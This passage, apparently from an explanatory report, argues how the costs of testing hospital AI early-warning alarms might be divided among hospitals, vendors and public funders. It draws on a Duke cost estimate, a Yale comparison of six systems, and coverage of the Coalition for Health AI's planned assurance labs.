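100 × $60,000 − $150,000 = $5.85 million

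to all of them together. Three hospitals would be enough to justify it. Yet no hospital would gain by paying for it alone, and each might wait for another to do so. The benefit would be smaller if the vendor retrained the alarm at every hospital, because each would then have a somewhat different rule.

This suggests dividing the costs. Hospitals should pay for their own silent trials and integration audits, because the results depend on local patients and equipment. The vendor should pay for training-data records, because it can produce them once for everyone and include the cost in its price. The vendor could also fund studies of its own model's rule, but it might lose sales if it published a fault, so an independent tester should choose the methods and report the results. Public funding makes more sense for research on better methods of explanation, because that research would help users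 of many companies' products and no single vendor could collect much of the benefit.

Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, make a similar case for public investment. Their team at Duke University's health system estimated that introducing one model at one institution cost nearly $220,000. They put the cost of doing the same at all American hospitals at nearly $40 million. At the Duke price, that would cover only about 180 hospitals, so they must have assumed that most would pay far less. Their broader point does not depend on the exact total. Hospitals often use whatever their records vendor supplies, even if it performs poorly, because connecting a better product takes so much work. Sendak and colleagues want national infrastructure to make hospitals' data more compatible, and public money to train staff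 outside the richest university hospitals.

Shared testing would be especially useful for alarms like the one in the example. KFF Health News describes a Yale study that compared six early-warning systems and found huge differences between them. Running the data took a supercomputer several days, which an ordinary hospital could not arrange. A hospital that saw such a comparison before choosing a product might avoid a bad alarm, instead of spending $240,000 to discover its faults.

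Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reported that the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, was creating a network of "assurance labs" to do this kind of work. Shared labs could spare hospitals much duplicated effort. But if technology companies help run the labs that judge their products, hospitals will need to know who paid for each test and whether the lab was free to publish a bad result.
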